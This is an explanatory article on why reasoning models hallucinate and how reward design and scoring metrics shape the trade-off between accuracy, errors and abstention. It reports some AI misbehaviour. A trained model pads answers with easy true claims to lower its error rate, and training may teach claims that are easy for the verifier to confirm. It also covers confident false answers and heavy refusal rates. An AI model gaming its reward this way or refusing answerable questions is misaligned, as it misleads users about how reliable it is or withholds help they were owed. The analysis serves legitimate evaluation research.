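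R1, by contrast, may not have made more claims than V3. Its estimated total is only 8% higher, which is too small a difference to trust. But R1 gave fewer supported claims, and a larger share of its claims were unsupported. Its claims were less reliable than V3's on these prompts, and extra length cannot account for most of the difference.

GPT-4o chose the less accurate answers more often when it compared two answers to the same prompt. It chose QwQ's over Qwen's 68% of the time and R1's over V3's 55% of the time. Preference tuning with a model as the judge could therefore reward extra, unsupported detail.

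### Rewarding accuracy without rewarding brevity

Chen and colleagues then tried to train a reasoning model to write accurate long answers. If the reward is precision, a model can get a perfect score by stating a single fact that it is sure of. Rewarding the number of correct facts instead can lead a model to add facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law without saying anything more about him.

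Their reward therefore has three parts. For an answer with T claims, of which F have support, it is

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The first part rewards precision, the second rewards supported detail and the third rewards relevance. To measure relevance, a language model compares the answer with one from a reference model. The constants λ and μ weight detail and relevance. The logarithm makes each additional fact worth less than the one before. Answers in the wrong format score −1.

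VeriScore originally took about two minutes per answer, too slow to score thousands of answers during training. The researchers cut this to less than five seconds by running its steps in parallel. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on the most precise of ten answers to each of about 3,000 prompts, which raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but reduced the number of supported claims by a quarter. They then used reinforcement learning on another 4,000 prompts with different versions of the reward. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

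| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
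| All three, high weight on detail (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The researchers chose the version with precision and relevance as their main model. It made 13% fewer claims than the original but half as many unsupported ones, so most of the improvement came from more reliable claims.

The last version in the table is more useful for judging the effect of length. Its answers contained about 61 claims, a third more than the original model's, but 23% fewer unsupported ones. Longer answers therefore don't have to contain more false claims, even from a model with only 8 billion parameters and no search tool. But GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers slightly more often, because the new version added general facts with little bearing on the question. A model can lower its error rate per claim by padding an answer with easy, true claims, and neither precision nor the number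 of supported claims will reveal the padding.

An older method, training on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt, gave 67.8% precision, nearly the same as the main model, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. More accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so a model trained on such pairs can learn to be brief instead of accurate. The researchers had already limited this by using only pairs of answers within 10% of each other in length.

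No human checked these results, since earlier researchers had estimated that human checking costs about $4 per answer. Chen and colleagues also used VeriScore for both training and evaluation, although with different language models inside it. Some of the improvement could come from the model learning to write claims that are easy for VeriScore to confirm.

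## When each claim becomes less reliable

Making more claims can't explain every increase in false ones. DeepSeek-R1's long-form answers were hardly longer than DeepSeek-V3's, but a larger share of R1's claims were unsupported. On short questions, lower reliability means a higher error rate per attempt, which can have three causes. A model may attempt harder questions, which is the selection effect. It may recall facts less well and get questions wrong that it used to get right. Or its confidence may no longer track its accuracy, so it declines questions it could have answered and answers ones it should have declined.

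To tell these causes apart, a researcher could make both models answer every question and state their confidence each time.

| Cause of the higher error rate | Accuracy when the model must answer everything | How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting harder questions | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Recalling facts less well | Lower | May be unchanged |
| Confidence no longer tracks accuracy | Unchanged | Worse |

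Most studies of reasoning training have collected only part of this data.

### Accuracy under three kinds of training

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a set of 17,944 easier trivia questions. The models had to answer from memory. Developers had trained the reasoning models in one of three ways: fine-tuning on examples of long chains of thought followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, or fine-tuning alone, usually on examples from a stronger reasoning model (distillation).

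| Training | Counterpart → reasoning model | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
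| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Examples only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1 Distill | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1 Distill | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B → R1 Distill | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B → R1 Distill | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

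Yao and colleagues conclude that the full training sequence generally reduces hallucination, while either stage alone increases it. But they report only accuracy, which an abstention lowers as much as a false answer does. Their grader, another language model, could mark a response as not attempted, but they do not report how many responses it marked this way.

Accuracy alone can hide a large change in behaviour. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on SimpleQA, turning on thinking in Qwen3-8B more than halved its wrong answers but slightly lowered its accuracy. The gains in the first group suggest that those reasoning models recalled more facts. The losses in the other two groups could come from false answers, abstentions or responses that never reached an answer, so they don't show whether the error rate per attempt or the willingness to answer changed.

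The comparison between kinds of training is also uneven. Yao and colleagues trained no models themselves, and the models' developers used different data and training schedules. Yao and colleagues compared all eight models in the last two groups with base models, which have only been through pretraining, but in the first group they did this only for GLM-4-Z1-32B. The Qwen3-32B comparison shows the effect of thinking in a single trained model, so we can't use it to judge how its developers should have trained it.

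### Repeated thoughts and mismatched answers

Yao and colleagues looked for two faults in the responses they counted as hallucinations. In the first, flaw repetition, a model keeps repeating the same mistaken reasoning. DeepMath-Zero did this when asked what a character in the television series *House of the Dragon* says about living in fear. It wrote a line about life being "a game of fear", then repeated variations of it until it reached its length limit, without giving an answer. Yao and colleagues count this as a hallucination even though the model made no final claim that could be false.

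The second fault is a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. Asked who founded a jazz group called the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled Qwen model settled on Freddie Keppard in its chain of thought, with some doubt, and then answered "Fred Hager". Yao and colleagues list Keppard as correct. (The group was actually Jelly Roll Morton's, so the example shows a mismatch but not the loss of a right answer.)

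Neither fault is common enough to explain most failures. On TriviaQA, flaw repetition appeared in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's failed responses and a mismatch in 4.3%. The model failed on about 66% of the questions, so the two faults together affected at most 12.5% of all questions. Its accuracy had fallen by 20 points. Even if it would have answered every affected question correctly without the faults, at least 7 points of that fall must have another cause. In GLM-4-Z1-32B, from the first group, the rates were 5.8% for flaw repetition and 1.0% for a mismatch.

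DeepMath-Zero may have kept most of its knowledge but become worse at producing it. Yao and colleagues measured how much the parameters of four models had changed, and DeepMath-Zero's had changed least. The average change in GLM-4-Z1-32B was almost 300 times as large, yet that model became more accurate. Small changes can still alter a model's behaviour a great deal, so they could have reduced DeepMath-Zero's accuracy without erasing many facts.

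### Three tests with little room to abstain

Li and Ng (2025) compared six pairs of models in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, first circulated as *The Hallucination Dilemma*. In two pairs, DeepSeek-V3 with R1 and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning. In the other four, the reasoning model was only trained to imitate R1's chains of thought.

They used three tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. On both, a language model judges whether the tested model's answers are truthful. HaluEval-QA has 10,000 questions with two candidate answers each, and the tested model has to pick the correct one.

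Hallucination rates rose in all six pairs on all three tests. Li and Ng give exact results for three of the pairs. They also tested GPT-4o and o1, which were not one of the six pairs, and o1 had lower rates than GPT-4o.

| Comparison | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 47.0% → 54.8% | 29.4% → 48.2% | 40.9% → 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1 Distill | 63.3% → 93.1% | 61.6% → 88.4% | 68.0% → 96.9% |
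| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct → R1 Distill | 73.6% → 91.2% | 63.3% → 85.4% | 87.8% → 95.4% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 41.0% → 37.6% | 37.4% → 29.8% | 46.9% → 44.0% |

The HaluEval-QA prompts told the models to give a final answer and did not offer "I don't know" as an option, so the benchmark comes close to the forced test described above. Both models in a pair must answer the same questions, so R1's extra 19 points of errors can't come from attempting harder ones. The result also can't show whether R1 would answer more often if it could decline. The TruthfulQA result is less clear because the benchmark counts a noncommittal reply as truthful. Some of the rise there could come from models answering questions they used to evade.

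The HaluEval-QA rates are suspiciously high, however. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, but the distilled Qwen model was wrong 88% of the time, which ignorance alone would not explain. The model may have systematically preferred the false candidate, or it may often have failed to give its choice in the required form. Formatting failures would raise its measured error rate without showing that it makes false claims.

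Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval-QA responses in which R1 was wrong and V3 had been right. Most often, R1 had made a mistake in an intermediate step. The next most common problem was that R1 reasoned soundly but gave an answer that didn't match its reasoning, as in the Red Hot Peppers example. In other cases, R1 found the right answer but kept reasoning and changed it to a wrong one. Li and Ng chose only questions on which R1 did worse, so they can describe its new errors but not how many of V3's errors the same reasoning corrected.

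### Why false steps survive training

When the reward depends only on the final answer, a chain of thought can contain a false statement and still receive the full reward. GRPO, which Li and Ng also used, then makes every part of that response more likely, including the false statement. If the final answer is wrong, GRPO makes the true statements in the chain less likely along with the false ones.

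Li and Ng add three mathematical arguments. The first concerns how noisy the training signal is when a model rarely succeeds. If p is the chance of a correct answer, then

variance of the training signal ÷ square of its average = (1 − p)/p

This ratio is 1 for a question the model gets right half the time and 99 for one it gets right 1% of the time. In the second case, training therefore gets no signal from most responses and an unusually large one from the rare correct response. The second argument is that a model that is rarely right has to keep trying different answers to find one that is rewarded, and many of the answers it tries will be false. The third is that a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training doesn't move it away from that answer.

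These arguments better explain why training may fail to remove errors than why it would add new ones. They also do little to explain abstention. Under the third argument, training would be just as unable to change a model that always replied "I don't know", because that model would also earn zero on every response.

### Rewarding each true step

Li and Ng's remedy, called FSPO, scores each sentence of the reasoning as well as the final answer. A checking model compares the sentence with relevant Wikipedia passages. The sentence earns 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. For N sentences,

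reward = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + average score of the N sentences

Suppose a chain has four sentences, and the passages support two and contradict one. The average sentence score is 0.25, so the response earns 1.25 with a correct answer and 0.25 with a wrong one. FSPO also changes how training treats individual sentences. If the response scores above its group's average, training makes the contradicted sentence less likely and the rest more likely. If it scores below average, training still makes the two supported sentences more likely and the rest less likely.

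Li and Ng trained three small models on about 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions that require combining several facts.

| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | GSM8K accuracy (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 61.8% → 41.6% | 52.0% → 17.0% | 60.5% → 48.0% | 65.2% → 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.3% → 46.0% | 61.6% → 35.3% | 68.0% → 50.0% | 73.2% → 89.4% |
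| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 73.6% → 58.9% | 63.3% → 32.9% | 87.8% → 58.0% | 77.5% → 86.2% |

Some of these gains would probably have come from any training on factual questions. For a fairer comparison, Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on the same data with a reward for the final answer only. FSPO did better on HaluEval-QA and a mathematics test. It also did better than a version that used the combined reward but treated every sentence alike. Responses under FSPO were about as long as those under the ordinary reward, and a larger share of their content was factual, so the model did not improve by saying less.

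The large improvement on HaluEval-QA may be partly due to familiarity, since the benchmark's questions come from HotpotQA, one of the two sources of FSPO's factual training data. FSPO can make a model's statements more reliable, but its reward still doesn't favor declining a question over giving a wrong final answer.

### When confidence stops tracking accuracy

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this ideal. Researchers group the model's answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers. A perfect score is 0.

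Yao and colleagues asked models each TriviaQA question ten times and estimated their confidence from how often they repeated their most common answer. The calibration error rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, from 0.112 to 0.127 for the 14-billion-parameter R1 Distill, and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, but fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B.

A model's calibration can worsen because it gets more answers wrong while its answers stay as consistent as before, which may have happened to DeepMath-Zero. That wouldn't explain Qwen3-14B's worse calibration, because its accuracy on TriviaQA rose slightly. Its ten answers probably agreed with one another more often without a matching rise in accuracy.

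Yao and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly. They conclude that some kinds of reasoning training destroy information about uncertainty inside the model, but their reported numbers do not support this. Nine of the ten classifier accuracies are identical to the models' own TriviaQA accuracies. For MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, the classifier's reported accuracy is 15.5%, whereas predicting failure for every question would have been right about 85% of the time.

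In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled experiment that compared one model before and after training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, rewarding only correct answers. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but in two-thirds of cases the researchers had removed some or all of the relevant ones. They then asked the model for an answer and a confidence level on HotpotQA and six other tests, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

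They also used AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The last rows show results for RLCR, a different reward that also scores the stated confidence.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
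| Before training | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Before training | Six other tests | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | Six other tests | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | Six other tests | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the six other tests, ordinary training left accuracy almost unchanged and made calibration worse. The model could not abstain, so the steady accuracy means that each answer was about as reliable as before and only the model's confidence had changed. The last row of the table of causes shows this pattern.

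After training, the model evidently gave almost every answer near-100% confidence. A model that gives every answer 100% confidence has a calibration error equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.5. The trained model's calibration errors did match its error rates, at 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other tests. Its calibration on HotpotQA improved only because more of its answers were right.

A model like this cannot use its stated confidence to decide when to abstain, because every answer clears any threshold. Its risk-coverage curve would be flat. The base model was not much better, with an AUROC of 0.54. But training had not removed all trace of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues instead measured confidence by the probability the trained model assigned to the words of its answer, AUROC was 0.72 on HotpotQA and 0.60 elsewhere.

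RLCR subtracts a penalty for misplaced confidence. If q is the stated confidence,

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

Under RLCR, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.4 on average if the model claims certainty, and 0.09 if it states 30% confidence. A model that reports its confidence accurately earns p² on average, where p is the chance of being right, so it still does best by choosing its most probable answer. RLCR does not reward abstaining either, but it gives users a confidence estimate they can act on.

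Two papers from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also found that rewarding only correctness in mathematics and programming makes models overconfident in wrong answers. It argues that improving accuracy and calibration together pulls training in conflicting directions, and it separates the two objectives. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model that initially states nearly the same confidence every time explores too few alternatives for a reward like RLCR's to work well. The paper proposes first fine-tuning the model to state a wider range of confidence levels.

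The evidence is mixed. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than non-reasoning ones, and that Qwen3 was better calibrated with thinking than without. Non-reasoning models also improved when the researchers gave them three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning to imitate. So writing out doubts before answering may help a model judge its confidence, even if a reward for correct answers alone makes it more certain. Which effect is larger could differ between models.

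### Thinking as an aid to memory

Gekhman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B could recall more facts with reasoning turned on, which suggests that reasoning doesn't damage recall. They asked each simple factual question up to 100 times and counted the questions a model answered correctly at least once. Reasoning raised this number for all three models on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. However, a question counts even if the model answers it correctly once and incorrectly 99 times, so the number doesn't measure abstention or how reliable each attempt is.

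Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation, whatever the text contains. Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 20.6% on a corrected subset of SimpleQA. Its accuracy was 26.2% when the researchers replaced its chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

Related facts also help. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but got it right with thinking, after listing the kings in order. It also got the name right with thinking turned off when the researchers supplied the facts from that list with the answer removed.

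False facts in the chain, by contrast, make a right answer less likely. On the SimpleQA subset, 41.4% of chains whose facts were all correct led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. A gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared chains for the same question, so it can't be fully explained by harder questions producing both more false facts and more wrong answers. These false facts are similar to the intermediate errors that Li and Ng describe, and to the invented support that longer thinking can produce.

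*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* distinguishes failed recall from missing knowledge. It first tests whether a model can complete a Wikipedia passage that stops just before a fact. If so, the model has stored the fact. A second test asks about the same fact without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall roughly 26–34%. Even with thinking, they failed to recall 11–12%. The scores exclude questions the models did not attempt, so they measure reliability per attempt.

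Obscure facts were hard mainly because the models could not recall them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages, but without thinking it could recall only 63.3% of those it had stored. For popular pages, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. A model that attempts more obscure questions will therefore fail to recall facts more often. To tell whether the model has become less reliable or is just attempting harder questions, a researcher has to compare answers to the same questions.

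Reinforcement learning does not have to make recall worse. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they can by default. Telling them to think step by step improves their answers to factual questions, though they don't need this instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct factual answers can improve their recall further.

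A general loss of recall is the least likely of the three causes for o3, because o3 gave more right answers than o1 on both PersonQA and SimpleQA. It may still have done worse on the questions o1 answered, which OpenAI's totals would not show. The totals also don't include a confidence level for each answer, so they can't be used to tell whether the cause was harder questions or poorer judgement about which ones to attempt.

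## How the choice of metric changes the honesty gap

OpenAI's totals are enough to rank o3 and o1, but not to explain why o3's answers were less reliable than o1's. The ranking depends on the metric's denominator. On PersonQA, o3 is the best of three OpenAI models on one common metric and the worst on another.

### Four metrics for one test

The table uses the rates OpenAI published in the o3 system card. It treats them as shares of all questions, which is the more likely of the two readings.

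| Metric | Denominator | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | All questions | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong answers | All questions | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Wrong answers | Questions attempted | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Wrong answers | Questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% |

o3 comes first in the top row and last in the bottom one. It left only 8% of the questions unanswered, so when it failed to give the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one. o1 abstained on 37%.

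The metrics suit different purposes. For someone who asks a model many questions and uses all the answers, the relevant metric is wrong answers as a share of all questions. For someone deciding whether to trust a single answer, it is the error rate per attempt. The bottom row shows how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a false one instead of admitting ignorance, which is closest to what people mean by honesty.

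The metric in the bottom row also has a serious flaw. It ranks o4-mini above o3, although o3 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. A model's score can also get worse when the model learns something. Suppose a model gets 40% of the questions right, gets 30% wrong and abstains on 30%. Its rate is 50%, because it gives a wrong answer to half of the questions it doesn't get right. If it then learns the answers to two-thirds of the questions it used to decline, it gets 60% right and still 30% wrong, but its rate rises to 75%.

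### What a wrong answer costs

Combining right and wrong answers into one score requires a price for the wrong ones:

score = right share − penalty × wrong share

Compared with o1, o3 gets 12 percentage points more questions right and 17 points more wrong. It therefore scores higher if a right answer earns one point and the penalty for a wrong answer is below 12/17, or about 0.71 points.

| Penalty per wrong answer | Confidence at which a guess breaks even | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
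|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 39 | 42.5 | 12 |
| 0.71 | 41% | 36 | 36 | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 31 | 26 | −12 |
| 3 | 75% | −1 | −40 | −108 |

The second column comes from the threshold scoring rule that OpenAI's researchers proposed, worked backwards to give the confidence p at which a guess breaks even:

p = penalty/(1 + penalty)

For a penalty of 0.71, p is 41%, which is also the share of o3's net additional answers that were right (12 points out of 29). The two must match because o3 and o1 tie exactly when the additional answers add nothing to o3's net score. Choosing between the models on this test therefore depends on whether an answer with a 41% chance of being right is better than no answer.

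Rounding alone could put the break-even penalty anywhere from 0.61 to 0.81. It drops to 0.31 with o1's February figures, and on SimpleQA it is about 0.29. At a penalty of 0.5, o3 scores higher on PersonQA than o1 does with its April figures, but lower than o1 does with its February figures.

A negative score means that a model would have done better by always replying "I don't know". At a penalty of 3, all three models score below zero. But their prompts didn't mention a penalty, whereas the proposed rule would include it in the question. A penalty that researchers apply afterwards measures how cautious a model is by default, and the same model might decline far more often if the question included the penalty.

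On SimpleQA, OpenAI's comparison of gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong, 52% abstained) with o4-mini (24%, 75% and 1%) is much more lopsided. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but it has only 2 points more right answers and 49 points more wrong ones, so it comes out ahead only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 2/49, or about 0.04. To prefer o4-mini, a user would have to want guesses that have about a 4% chance of being right.

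The remaining metrics all favour gpt-5-thinking-mini. It was wrong on 54% of its attempts, compared with 76% for o4-mini. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave a false answer to 33% and o4-mini to 99%. OpenAI used the two models to argue against ranking models by accuracy. It also argued that the main benchmarks need new scoring rules, because a few new hallucination tests would have little effect while hundreds of established benchmarks still reward guessing.

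### Claude's refusals and o3's errors

The disagreement about how heavily to penalize wrong answers became public in August 2025, in OpenAI and Anthropic's joint evaluation. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and its own models, without web access, on SimpleQA and on facts about people. The second test fills templates with data from Wikidata, a public database, to produce requests such as giving a date for someone's infobox or writing a short biography.

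The Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions. On the questions about people, they hallucinated very little, while o3 and o4-mini refused just over a tenth as often and hallucinated more. o3 also gave more than twice as many fully correct responses as the Claude models.

OpenAI objected that so many refusals limit a model's usefulness, especially since the Claude models were often wrong even when they did answer. One prompt was for a short biography of the sculptor Sarah Fisher Ames, including her birth name. Opus 4 replied that it had no reliable information about her. o3 gave the name and several paragraphs about her life, which OpenAI presents as a correct response. Some refusals were for reasons other than missing information. Sonnet 4 declined on privacy grounds to name the building where the Indian YouTuber Dhruv Rathee got married, while Opus 4 named it.

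The opposing objection is that false answers mislead people who can't spot them. When asked how "the allegations" had affected the career of Asa Benveniste, a poet and publisher, o3 replied that he had died in 1990, so recent claims could not have harmed it. According to OpenAI, the question's premise was false. GPT-4o corrected it and the Claude models declined to answer, but a reader of o3's reply would believe that someone had made allegations against him. After a refusal, the user has to search for the answer but knows that a search is needed.

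OpenAI accepts much of this second objection. In the same exercise, it said that a refusal is preferable to an inaccurate answer when a model is unsure, and nine days later it wrote that errors are worse than abstentions. The two companies' models differ in how strongly they favor abstaining over risking an error.

On SimpleQA, though, no price makes the Claude models the best choice, because their ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same as o3's. Call this ratio r. A model's score is then

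score = wrong share × (r − penalty)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is below r, every model scores above zero, and o3 scores highest because it answered the most questions. If the penalty is above r, every model scores below zero. The Claude models then beat o3, but a model that refused every question would beat them all. To be the best choice at some penalty, the Claude models would have needed a higher ratio of correct to wrong answers than o3, which means declining mainly the questions they would have got wrong. The ratios were only roughly equal, so a small advantage for the Claude models could still make them the best choice over a narrow range of penalties.

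The results for GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, are harder to explain. OpenAI reports that it did better than every other model, including o3, on the test of facts about people. But in OpenAI's PersonQA results from earlier that year, GPT-4o hallucinated on 52% of questions and o3 on 33%. The two tests cover the same kind of knowledge but lead to opposite conclusions about whether the reasoning model is less reliable. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o in between, or the new test may have suited it better. OpenAI also did not explain how it weighed refusals against errors when it ranked GPT-4o first.

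Both tests also banned the tools that people normally use with these models. OpenAI found SimpleQA almost trivial for the models when they could browse. It suggested that its models had been optimised on the assumption that they could search, so without search they might guess at answers they would otherwise have looked up.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes a factual test that reports several of these metrics side by side. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The models answer without tools and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. Another model grades each response as correct, partly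 correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the right figure is 24.8, an answer of 25 is partly correct.

The benchmark's hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

Right answers do not appear in the denominator. Apart from the partly correct answers, this is the metric in the bottom row of the PersonQA table. A reader can convert it into a share of all questions:

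wrong share = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

The main score, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index, is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered incorrectly. A wrong answer therefore loses as much as a right answer gains (a penalty of 1), so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The figures marked "estimated" below are derived from figures that Jackson and colleagues published. The error rates per attempt leave out partly correct answers.

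| Model | Right | Wrong (estimated) | Hallucination rate | Error rate per attempt (estimated) | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% (estimated) | 46% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% | −10 (estimated) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% | −6 (estimated) |

GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, but the answers Haiku gave were no more likely to be correct. Haiku could answer far fewer questions correctly, and it declined most of the rest.

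Whether Haiku or GPT-5 ranks higher depends on the penalty. At a penalty of 1, Haiku scores about −6 and GPT-5 about −10. At 0.5, Haiku scores about 5 and GPT-5 about 14. Jackson and colleagues suggest 0.5 for a future version, because at a penalty of 1 a model that refused every question would have come fourth out of 36. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a new version of its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy for current models, so its results can't be compared with the older ones. A different model leads on each of its three metrics. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%), and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score for right minus wrong answers (54, compared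 with 46 for Fable 5.1).

These figures imply that Fable 5.1 got about 22% of all questions wrong. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and score of 54 imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore gave 9 points more right answers than Carbon and 17 points more wrong ones, almost the same differences as between o3 and o1 eighteen months earlier. Fable 5.1 scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.54. The gap between the two models looks much larger when measured by hallucination rate, which is roughly 69% for Fable 5.1 and 11% for Carbon.

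A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer only a few. Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% but is not among the top three for right minus wrong answers, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis at one point listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model without reasoning, as having the lowest rate, 1%.

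### Scoring rules inside a general index

OpenAI argued that the main benchmarks should stop rewarding guesses. Artificial Analysis now does something close to this in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one number. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%, so a model that guesses at everything gets nothing for the second part.

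However, including the hallucination rate gives the index the same flaw. Suppose a model gets 68% of the questions right and 22% wrong, and abstains on 10%. It scores 6.8 points for accuracy and about 1.6 for avoiding hallucinations, or 8.4 in total. If it then learns the answers to all the questions it declined, it gets 78% right and still 22% wrong. Because it no longer abstains, its hallucination rate is 100% and it scores only the 7.8 points for accuracy. Its total falls even though it gives more right answers and no more wrong ones. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer would avoid this problem.

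Artificial Analysis applies a much harsher rule on a separate test of legal work. A single material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement. The denominator is the number of tasks, so a model that writes longer documents runs a greater risk of scoring zero on each one.

### Rates that lose their denominators

News reports often omit the denominator, which can change what a rate means. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* correctly explains that Grok 4.20 gave a wrong answer about one time in five when it didn't have the right one. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) presents a 22% rate for Grok as a share of all questions, which could be true only if Grok had answered none of them correctly. It also gives Carbon a rate of 4.2%, whereas Artificial Analysis lists 11% for Carbon and 4%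 for Argon.

Ratios between models also depend on the metric. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 hallucinated three times as much as GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, based on AA-Omniscience rates of 86% and 28%. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 was then the most accurate model on the test, with 57% right. If the 86% is for the same setting, GPT-5.5 got about 37% of all questions wrong (86% of the 43% it didn't get right). GLM-5.2 got at most 28% of all questions wrong. If it answered 30% correctly, it got about 20% wrong, and the ratio would be less than two.

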